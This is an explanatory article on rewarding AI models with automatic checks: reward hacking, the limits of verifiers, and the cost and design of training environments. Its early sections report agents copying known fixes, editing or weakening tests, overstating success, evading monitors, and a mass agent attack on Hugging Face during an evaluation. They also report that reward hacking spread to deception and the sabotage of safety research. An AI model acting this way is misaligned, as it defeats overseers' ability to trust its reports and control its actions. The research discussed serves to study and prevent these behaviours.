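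In other cases from 2026, agents looked up the answer instead of working it out. According to Rogero, the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and the reviewing model judged that 63 per cent of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. Retrieved code may be entirely correct, so better tests would not reject it. If this happened in training, the model would learn from the reward to look for published fixes.

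*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes in a task and has a program record whether the agent uses them, so nobody has to judge whether it cheated. The count is exact for the planted loopholes, but it cannot cover loopholes that nobody has thought of.

The most serious case so far began in July 2026 during an evaluation of hacking skills at OpenAI. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers, and that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

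### Does cheating lead to other misbehaviour?

A model that cheats on coding tests produces bad code. It might also learn something more general, for example that it should pursue a high score regardless of what people have asked for.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of this question in production RL, the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses to train Claude. According to Rogero, a model that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt systems that monitored it and sabotage safety research. Safety researchers most want to prevent these other behaviours, whereas reward hacking on its own may be easy to spot and fairly harmless.

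The team tried several remedies, including training on human feedback, which removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested such a model only in conversation would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

A remedy called inoculation prompting worked better. During training, researchers tell the model in its prompt that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks, but since it has permission, the reward reinforces following instructions instead of defying them. This would explain why the other misbehaviour becomes less common, although Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why the method works. He also notes a limitation, citing later work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. Anthropic's researchers recommend inoculation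 prompting as one of several layers of protection.

Inoculation does not make the reward more accurate. The model continues to earn rewards for work it has not done, so a developer who wants it to program better still has to fix the tests.

Such problems also occur outside tests. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained severe cases. The study does not show that training on hackable tests caused the behaviour.

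### Can engineers fix it?

Most of the hacks described here depended on a specific, repairable fault. An agent can't edit tests it can't reach or copy answers that the scorer keeps on another machine. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero. DeepSeek also hid the tests when it trained R1. On this view, reward hacking is an ordinary security problem that developers can solve with hidden tests, better isolation and repaired environments.

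Developers can also look for faults in a verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to see where it goes wrong. In the paper's experiments, simple search methods exploited realistic bugs planted in verifiers for maths, code and tool use, producing behaviour that scored well but was seldom correct. Developers who run the same search before training can fix the bugs it finds. They should also compare a strict version of the verifier with a permissive one and inspect the cases where the results differ.

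These fixes have drawbacks. Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Agents that can see the tests can learn requirements that the task description may omit, such as the function name `get_annotation` in OpenAI's audit. Making the tests read-only restored legitimate performance and stopped agents from editing them, but it did not prevent special-casing. For formatting instructions, a program can count paragraphs but can't check whether they answer the request, so developers have added a reward model or a language-model judge. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that this takes extra memory and computing throughout training. It also brings back a learned grader, which RLVR was supposed to make unnecessary.

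Repairs can also go out of date. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers built decision tasks from explicit rules so they could compute the correct reward exactly, then damaged the verifier in seven ways. A verifier that lacked one current rule gave the wrong decision in 10.1 per cent of 124,416 possible situations.

Another approach is to have a model watch for cheating and penalise it. Zhong and colleagues found that such monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench tasks. Suppose a cheat gets a reward of 1 if the monitor misses it and −1 if the monitor catches it. At a detection rate of 65 per cent, the average reward for cheating is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30, so training discourages it. But if the monitor catches a particular trick only 10 per cent of the time, the average reward for that trick is 0.90 − 0.10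 = 0.80. Training will then favour the trick that the monitor is worst at spotting.

METR warned in 2025 that penalising cheating could teach models to hide it, and cited experiments in which models learned to evade a monitor. It preferred using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scorer. Moya and colleagues propose a correction based on audits. It reduced hacking and increased correctness in their experiments on simple one-step decision problems, but it requires auditors who can recognise a correct response.

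It is unclear whether this cheating will persist as models improve, because the comparisons Rogero lists give conflicting results. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models also tended to cheat more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. On SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark, more capable models cheated less overall. Developers' training choices seem to matter at least as much as capability, which supports the view that the problem is fixable.

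However, the methods of cheating have become more sophisticated. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the commands that agents could use to find solutions online, the agents tried others. The cheats METR saw from GPT-5.6 Sol included submissions designed to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

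Difficulty matters because developers train on problems near the limit of what a model can do, where honest success is rare and a successful cheat earns a reward that most other attempts don't. Long tasks also require agents to have internet access, tools and a working computer, which give them more ways to reach the scorer. Engineers can close each loophole they find, but a verifier that held up in training one model has been tested only against the tricks that model could discover, so they have to search for loopholes again with the next model.

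## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

The case for verifiable rewards rests largely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. This is true only of some tasks, and it also depends on what the check is supposed to rule out. If it were true of every task, a developer could train a model to do things nobody knows how to do, just by checking its attempts.

### Sudoku and the class NP

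A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits filled in. The player has to complete it so that every row, every column and each of nine smaller squares contains all the digits from 1 to 9. With 50 empty cells, there are 9⁵⁰ ways to fill the grid, a number with 48 digits. A good player rules out most of them without trying them, but may still run into several dead ends. To check a finished grid, she only has to confirm that the 27 rows, columns and squares each contain all nine digits and that the original digits are unchanged.

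Problems like this belong to a class that computer scientists call NP. As Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains, NP contains yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If the question is whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, the finished grid is a certificate. On a grid with N rows, the check makes 3N² cell reads, so doubling N makes it about four times as long. The class P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same.

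In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying them all. Fortnow believes that P and NP are different, but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, because it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. In October and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic claimed results on related questions, including faster algorithms for a central problem in NP. Eurasia Review points out that these results would not settle whether P equals NP even if they are correct.

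A proof either way might not change much in practice. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP but only through an algorithm too slow to use, or the classes could differ while existing programs still solve the cases people care about. P versus NP is about how running time grows in the worst case, so we would not learn from the answer how well a language model finds or checks solutions to ordinary problems.

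NP also guarantees a certificate only when the answer is yes. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could confirm the length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter route existed took another 14 months and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. A developer could therefore easily check whether to reward a policy for beating a given length, but not whether to reward it for finding the shortest route.

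### Tasks that are as hard to check, or harder

AI researcher Jason Wei's July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Answering a question from the BrowseComp set may require browsing hundreds of websites, but a direct search can often confirm a proposed answer. Wei also gives examples where checking is not much easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it, and proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

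Shortcuts for checking sums have weaknesses. In casting out nines, the checker adds the digits of each number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 9. For 58 + 67, both numbers leave a remainder of 4, so the answer should leave a remainder of 8. The correct answer, 125, does. The method needs no carrying and catches about eight in nine random wrong answers. But a pupil who knows how it works can write 8 as the answer and pass without adding the original numbers.

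### Who pays for the answer key?

Wei's most useful point for reward design is that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. A program can check the answer to a competition problem at once if it has an answer key, and it can check code without anybody reading it if it has good test cases. Somebody still has to solve the problem or write the tests before training starts.

If this preparation costs K and each check costs c, then preparation and n checks together cost K + cn, or K/n + c per check. The preparation cost per check therefore falls as the policy attempts the same problem more times. DeepSeek collected 16 answers each time it gave R1-Zero a question, so it could use each key at least 16 times. But the policy learns nothing from a problem once every attempt succeeds, so developers have to keep preparing new problems as the policy improves.

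Other people had already done much of this work when AI developers started using it. Competition organisers had written maths problems with answers, and open-source programmers had written tests for their own projects. They did not have AI training in mind, which helps explain why some of the tests reject correct solutions. Harder problems may need new work from experts, such as the mathematicians who wrote and vetted FrontierMath.

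A language model can prepare answers with less effort, but it may leave some out. Wei uses the request "Name a Dutch soccer player" to show that preparation doesn't always make checking trivial. A list of famous players helps, but a correct answer may not be on it. Recognising that an unfamiliar name belongs to a Dutch player is a different skill from listing every Dutch player. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar weakness when models wrote their own lists of acceptable answers. The main fault was that the lists omitted correct answers with no sign that anything was missing. Test suites written by models also tended to reject correct alternatives.

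Some problems can be scored without an answer key. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps improving those that score well. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can measure any proposed arrangement, so the system can improve on the best known answer without anyone knowing the best possible one. As with the Swedish route, the measurement does not show whether a better answer exists.

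### Can a visitor verify a website?

Wei also says that a team of engineers needs many years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but that any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. A visitor can see whether pages load and photos appear, but not whether the site stores passwords safely, keeps strangers from reading her private messages, or would survive a sudden rush of users. Trying a few actions can't show her that the site is secure, because security depends on what the site does with every input an attacker might send.

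A researcher who claims to have found a security hole in a website can prove it by breaking in. There is no equivalent proof that a site has no holes, since others may remain after the owner repairs one. Rewarding a policy for building websites that satisfy visitors would therefore give it no incentive to make the sites secure.

### When checking is impossible in general

The examples from NP are also a biased sample. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easier than producing in general. Checking can be harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

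This comparison is a little unfair, because the author writes one program of their choice, while the checker has to judge every program that anyone could write. The one-word program is easy to judge too, since a program without loops or recursion always stops. If a program is too complicated to judge, the checker can ask for a simpler one or for a proof that it stops.

Asking for evidence helps with other problems too. A person can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, such as 13 and 17 to get 221. If the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product, but the person who chose them can provide them as evidence. Similarly, Lean accepts a theorem only with a proof that its kernel can check. Rejecting every unclear answer means rejecting some correct ones, though, which makes rewards sparser in training. Requiring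 evidence works only if the policy can find correct answers that are also easy to check.

A more practical argument that checking is easier than producing is that people delegate work all the time. Referees can review a scientific paper in much less time than it took to write, and auditors catch some frauds with a fraction of the effort that went into them. But referees are allowed to miss errors, and auditors can deter fraud without catching every case. Far fewer people would think reviewing was easy if they had to find every mistake in a paper whose author had worked hard to hide them.

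The remaining disagreement is about hidden flaws. An optimist would say that a second expert or AI system can look for them, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. A pessimist would answer that flaws nobody can point out leave no record, so knowing of few examples is weak evidence that they are rare. Researchers can partly test how well checkers find flaws by planting some, or by using tasks where flaws may be exposed later, such as code that an attacker breaks into. Neither method can measure how many flaws escape both researchers and attackers.

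### What a reward has to check

These examples involve three jobs that all go by the name of checking:

- **Checking one given answer.** A visitor tries a website, or a teacher casts out nines on the homework of a pupil who does not know the trick.
- **Checking every answer that an optimiser might submit.** The check has to remain reliable when the pupil, or the policy, is looking for answers that pass.
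- **Checking that the tested property is the wanted one.** Somebody has to decide whether pages that load are all that the owner wants from a website.

A reward has to do all three jobs. They look easy in Sudoku because the rules define exactly what the player wants and a program can apply them to any grid. Wei's comparison of the time it takes to solve a task and to check a solution covers only the first job.

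Checking one answer is much less demanding than checking a whole training run. Suppose a policy stumbles on a wrong answer that the verifier accepts once in a million attempts. A person who checks a single answer can ignore this risk. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million answers, so the chance of at least one such accident would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,300,000 ≈ 0.995.

If the other 15 answers in the group fail, GRPO gives the accidental success an advantage of +3.87, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat it. Whether the trick then spreads depends on whether it also works on other problems. A verifier only needs to reject the bad answers that the policy might produce during training, but nobody can list these in advance.

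*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets out similar requirements. A verifier should be sound, meaning that what it accepts is correct. It should also need much less compute than the generator and stay robust when the generator trains against it. According to the paper, such verifiers exist only in formal domains like proofs, running programs and games. That claim is too strong for running programs, since models have altered tests and written code that detects them.

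The paper's simulation shows why robustness needs a separate test. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates, using a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, gave 50.2 per cent of the improvement that a perfect verifier would give. The verifier's errors were random, so they reduced the improvement without systematically favouring worse answers. If a verifier has a particular weakness, such as accepting any answer with the right remainder, selection can favour answers that exploit it.

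A completely reliable check can still test the wrong thing. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof by one of its models of a conjecture that had been open for 47 years, along with a version in Lean. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company warns in its documentation that Lean does not establish whether the formal statements capture everything claimed in the paper, and that no human mathematician has checked the proof. The same problem can arise when a model grades ordinary written proofs. One of the grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the model to reject a proof of "something different from what was asked".

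Mathematicians may also want more than a correct proof. OpenAI's model wrote a 166-page solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the solution is technically correct. James Maynard of Oxford said that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. If a reward measured only correctness, a proof that no one can learn from would still receive the full reward.

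### How well do language models check answers?

If no program can judge an answer, a developer may ask a language model to do it. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that the key to a successful AI is that it can tell for itself whether it is working correctly, because otherwise a person has to judge it and make the changes. He did not expect this to be easy. In a note dated the day before, he observed that it takes only a few words to claim that a book is lying on a table, but describing how to verify the claim, down to the sensations of picking the book up, would be very complicated.

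Language models are plausibly better at checking answers than at producing them. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that solving a problem requires discovering a long chain of steps that fit together, while checking a solution only requires judging whether the given steps are valid.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why reinforcement learning with a reward model works better than training a policy directly on the same human preferences, even though the reward model can't add information to the data. The best-supported explanation was that a good reward model can be simpler than a good policy, and so easier to learn from the data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that score well under a simple reward model. Checking an answer can therefore be easier to learn than producing one,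 even if checking takes just as long.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much models gain from checking their own work. A model answered school maths problems from GSM8K, scored its own answers, and kept those that scored above a threshold. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from this filtering. The table gives the relative gap, as a percentage, for Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 models.

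| Parameters | Multiple-choice verdict | Reasoning, then a yes-or-no verdict | Three methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.62 | −0.07 | −1.42 |
| 1.8 billion | 2.36 | 1.04 | 2.14 |
| 4 billion | 4.55 | 2.26 | 4.90 |
| 7 billion | 7.46 | 3.98 | 9.12 |
| 14 billion | −6.09 | 1.79 | −5.60 |
| 32 billion | −2.30 | 3.07 | −2.00 |
| 72 billion | 4.61 | 3.43 | 6.07 |

A negative number means that the answers got worse after the model removed those it thought were wrong. The 14-billion-parameter model's answers got worse with one checking method and better with another, so the result depends on how the model checks as well as on its size. These models are now old, and the figures are mainly useful as a sign that the gap can be small or even reversed.

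*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, describes Weaver, a system that combines the scores of several unreliable verifiers to make a better one. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model answer college-level multiple-choice questions many times and fitted curves to the results. On these curves, the share of questions with at least one right answer approaches 99 per cent as the number of attempts grows. Accuracy levels off at 84 per cent when Weaver chooses the answer and at 72 per cent when the most common answer is chosen. These figures are projections, and lucky guesses inflate the first, but Weaver's selection clearly helped, though it still missed many right answers.

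More recent work suggests that models are much better at recognising right answers than at catching their own wrong ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured what share of wrong answers different verifiers flagged:

| Verifier | Share of wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Public tests for code | 82–91% |
| Constraint checks for logic puzzles | 35–56% |
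| A language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems | 9–13% |

The language model was nearly always right when it flagged an answer, but it accepted about nine in ten of its mistakes.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for what this means in practice. If a share p of the answers are right, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability T and wrong ones with probability F, the share of accepted answers that are right is

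pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time and a verifier accepts all the right answers. If the verifier flags 11 per cent of the wrong ones, as a typical self-check did, accuracy among the accepted answers rises only to 43 per cent. If the verifier flags 87 per cent, as the code tests did, accuracy rises to 84 per cent.

Repeating a check with the same verifier does not always help. In a worked example from the same paper, 60 per cent of wrong answers each have a 75 per cent chance of passing a check, and the rest each have a 5 per cent chance. A single check accepts 47 per cent of the wrong answers. Taking the majority result of many checks raises that to 60 per cent, because the more convincing wrong answers now almost always pass. If both methods accept 90 per cent of right answers, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56 per cent with a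 single check to 50 per cent with the majority.

The imbalance also appears outside maths. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answered questions about medical images and then checked their own answers, in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The odds that a model misjudged its answer were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong. At that ratio, a model that misjudged 2 per cent of its right answers would misjudge about 53 per cent of its wrong ones. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question often fails to notice its mistake for the same reason.

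It can therefore help to use a different model as the checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that self-checking brought little benefit on any of its tasks, while using a checker from another model family often helped more. The benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Developers can also train a model to check solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained only to solve problems barely improved at checking solutions, and some got worse. Models trained to check their own solutions improved a great deal and could also judge another model's solutions. Even so, a policy may learn to fool a specially trained checker, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

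## How much useful work can be checked automatically?

A developer can use verifiable rewards only on tasks that have a usable check. Wei thinks this largely determines what AI will learn to do. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task, and he expects AI to solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make training easier:

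- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- speed: a check takes a few seconds
- scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once
- low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem

Andrej Karpathy's version, which Willison (2025) quotes, is about how much an AI can practise a task. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the AI can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Of these requirements, only resetting is missing from Wei's list. A model can retry a maths problem a thousand times from the same starting point, but a company can't launch the same product twice in an unchanged market.

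The table assesses four tasks against Wei's five conditions and Karpathy's extra one. The entries are rough judgements that assume the competition problem has an answer key and the bug fix has tests.

| Condition | Competition problem | Bug fix | Legal memo | Research direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Mostly | Partly, since lawyers disagree | Rarely at the time |
| Fast | Yes | Usually | No, a lawyer has to read it | No, it can take years |
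| Scalable | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Low noise | Mostly | Less so | No | No |
| Continuous reward | No | Partly, by tests passed | Partly, a lawyer can rank drafts | Hardly |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | The draft, but not the case | No |

Wei points out that averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems produces a continuous score. The score helps compare two models but doesn't rank two wrong answers to the same problem.

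The legal memo is easier to check than its column suggests. A program can confirm that the cited cases exist and that the quotations match, but it can't tell whether the advice is sound. A reward based on citations alone would be a proxy, and a policy could earn all of it with accurate citations and bad advice.

Wei's main evidence for his law is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so we can't tell from this evidence how much difference verifiability made.

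An easy check is also not always enough. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and anybody can time the result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had six AI models continue from a recent record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The two best were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1 per cent faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5 per cent faster. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each 1 per cent improvement takes people about $2,500 worth of labour, so $10,000 of human labour would buy about 4 per cent.

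METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at the history of records on seven optimisation problems, including this one, and found no clear acceleration, unlike in mathematics and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Wei's prediction was for the next few years, and METR did not train its agents on the speedrun, so these results don't refute it. But they suggest that ease of checking helps less when earlier competitors have already found most of the easy improvements.

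### Building tasks around a check

Developers can also create checkable tasks, most simply by writing a program that generates puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of over 100 generators and verifiers for subjects such as algebra, geometry, logic and common games. A generator for sums, for example, can pick the numbers, calculate the answer and add more digits to make the next problem harder. The supply of problems is practically endless, so each one takes almost no work to prepare.

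A person still has to choose the kinds of puzzle, write the rules for generating and checking them, and decide what makes one harder than another. Generating more problems also doesn't necessarily add variety, since the millionth sum has the same form as the first.

Office work seldom has one final answer, but it often leaves records that a program can inspect. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes 507 such tasks in five business domains. In one of them, a customer wants a quiet room added to a hotel booking:

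1. The booking starts with an empty list of special requests, and a support ticket is open.
2. The agent talks to a language model that plays the customer and gives the booking reference only when asked.
3. The agent can change records only through the tools it has for the task.
4. A program then compares the records with the expected ones, in which the booking contains the request and the ticket is solved.

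An agent that tells the customer it has added the request, but leaves the booking unchanged, fails. The order in which the agent uses its tools doesn't matter, because several routes can lead to the right result. This avoids one cause of false negatives. But the comparison covers the complete result, so an agent that recorded the same preference in different words would presumably fail unless the booking tool standardises the text. The agent must also tell the customer that the room is subject to availability. The database doesn't record whether it did, so a language model checks this one requirement.

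For each task, somebody had to specify the starting records, the customer's goal and private information, the available tools, the company's policies and the expected result. This is much more work than writing an answer key.

Microsoft built ThinkingBox for testing, but Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes an adapter that turns it into a reinforcement learning environment with a pass-or-fail reward. The adapter hides the source code of the checks from the agent, which blocks one way of cheating that METR saw in o3. The tasks also look suitably difficult for training some models. GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 models that Microsoft tested, attempted each task 20 times. It always passed 128 tasks, always failed 45, and had mixed results on the other 334, about two-thirds of the total. GRPO needs mixed results to learn from a task.

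Simulators extend checking to results that are slow or expensive to observe. NVIDIA includes them among possible sources of reward in a guide for developers. In chip design, a simulator can estimate how a circuit will perform before anyone manufactures it. A designer could turn the estimates into a reward such as

r = −(a × delay + b × power + c × area),

where a, b and c set how much each quantity matters. The designer has to choose these weights, the workloads to simulate and the physical effects to include. If the simulator ignores heat, the policy loses nothing by designing a chip that overheats. This is a handwritten reward function with several terms and coefficients, like the ones for the Lego arm. Its terms are closer to what the designer wants, though, since a buyer does care about speed and power use, whereas nobody cares how high a brick's bottom face is.

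### Who builds the environments, and what do they cost?

Companies now sell these environments to AI developers. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment startups and AI companies for Epoch AI. Mathematics and coding came first, but they found that demand was growing for everyday business work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making spreadsheets. They and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, give these prices:

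| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Better copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with an AI developer | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

A customer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 environment companies and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copied websites to develop ChatGPT Agent. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Developers still spend far more on computing. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 is around $19 billion, according to the same article.

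Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that the cost of computing justifies high prices for tasks. They assume that a policy makes 64 attempts at a task, writes 500,000 tokens in each, and that tokens cost $15 per million. One training run then costs

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

per task. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400, and it makes little sense to waste this much computing on a task that cost $100 and teaches the model badly. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely less on generated puzzles.

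Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so it would benefit if developers agreed. The figure also depends on their assumed group size of 64 answers per question, which they attribute to DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek used 16 to train R1-Zero, and with 16 the total falls to $600. The prices that Barber and Denain later heard were mostly below the forecast, though the argument that bad tasks waste computing holds at either figure.

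Much of the money pays for quality control. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that it is hard to manage them, stop them from handing the work to a language model, and check what they produce. For example, if a policy never solves a task, the task may be impossible. One founder dealt with this by having a second person solve the task without seeing the first person's solution, which adds to the cost.

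AI agents can't yet take over most of this work. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its coding agents complete research tasks without help. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 29 per cent of those that involved building environments for training and evaluation. Shared software can also reduce the labour. In October 2026, Scale Labs released AgentEnv, the framework on which Scale runs all the environments it builds.

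### Is this reward design under another name?

The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted much the same things from an environment as Irpan had wanted from a reward function. Most of all, they wanted to prevent a policy from getting a high reward without solving the task, which matches Irpan's requirement that a reward function be "ungameable". They also wanted the policy to succeed in at least 2 or 3 per cent of its attempts, so that the task is learnable. At 2 per cent, a group of 64 attempts has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one success.

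When a model trains on copied software, how well its reward reflects the real task depends on the copy as well as the scoring. One researcher complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. Microsoft's *Echoverse*, which describes a system for building practice applications, explains that shallow copies leave out permissions, shared data and audit histories, which cause much of the difficulty in real business software. A policy could score perfectly in such a copy without learning to handle a colleague editing the same record.

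The practical advice has hardly changed either. NVIDIA tells developers to start with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and to add intermediate rewards only if they measure real progress. Its example for a coding agent gives 0.1 for choosing the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing a partial test and 1 for finishing. An agent could collect 0.6 without completing the task, and NVIDIA warns that too much intermediate reward can teach a model to complete the rewarded steps instead of the task. It recommends that developers score 50 to 100 outputs before training and compare the scores with their own judgement.

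The hotel task requires only a description of the finished booking, which is easier to write than a score for every step towards it. The pretrained model can often complete the booking without partial credit. A person who knows the travel business can write the task without knowing much about reinforcement learning. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the subject and skill at prompting mattered more than machine learning skills. A mistake in one booking description affects only that task, although a mistake in a shared framework could affect thousands.

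In exchange, designers have to write and review many small reward functions instead of one large one. *Who Grades the Graders?*, which Scale Labs published in September 2026, is about verifiers for agents that use computers to process emails, make spreadsheets and draft financial memos. It notes that such verifiers supply both training rewards and test scores. If a developer uses the same faulty check for both, the test score will rise as the model learns to exploit the fault.

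### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

If models can apply what they learn on checkable tasks to other work, nobody needs to write a check for every kind of work. This transfer isn't always necessary. Wei notes that systems like AlphaEvolve can concentrate on a single unsolved problem, because a solution may be extremely valuable even if the system learns nothing that applies to other problems. But a lawyer's clients bring new questions, and a model trained on checkable tasks would have to apply what it learned to answer them.

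Earlier results are mixed on whether training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Verifiable rewards barely raised Tülu 3's average score across a range of tests, but training on single requests made Nemotron 3.5 Super better at longer conversations. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than other tasks do.

Environment builders hope that skills learned on more realistic tasks will transfer better. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) warns that agents may learn tricks that work only in the environment where they trained. It instead uses a detailed simulation of customer support at a company that sells computer parts. The data company Surge AI trained agents on office tasks in 27 categories, using a program to grade the final state, then tested them on separate benchmarks. It did not use those benchmarks to choose settings,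 rewards or the saved version of the model, so it avoided tuning the training to the tests. But the tests covered abilities such as using tools and calling functions correctly, which a program can also score. Success on them would show transfer between checkable tasks, but not to work that is harder for a program to score, such as a legal memo.

The optimistic view is that training on a wide enough range of environments will produce this further step. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned to do many tasks without separate training for each because its pretraining text was so broad, and a broad range of environments might have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats this as an open possibility and offers some evidence for it. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, and developers are unlikely to have trained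 them on it. On a test of rebuilding large software packages, models do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones.

Scores on very different benchmarks also tend to rise together. This could mean that models are gaining a general ability, but it would also happen if developers bought training data for each subject separately. A general ability should also help with work for which nobody has built an environment, while separate training data should not.

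OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents working alone succeed at practical research work, which is messier than most benchmarks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which could account for part of the rise.

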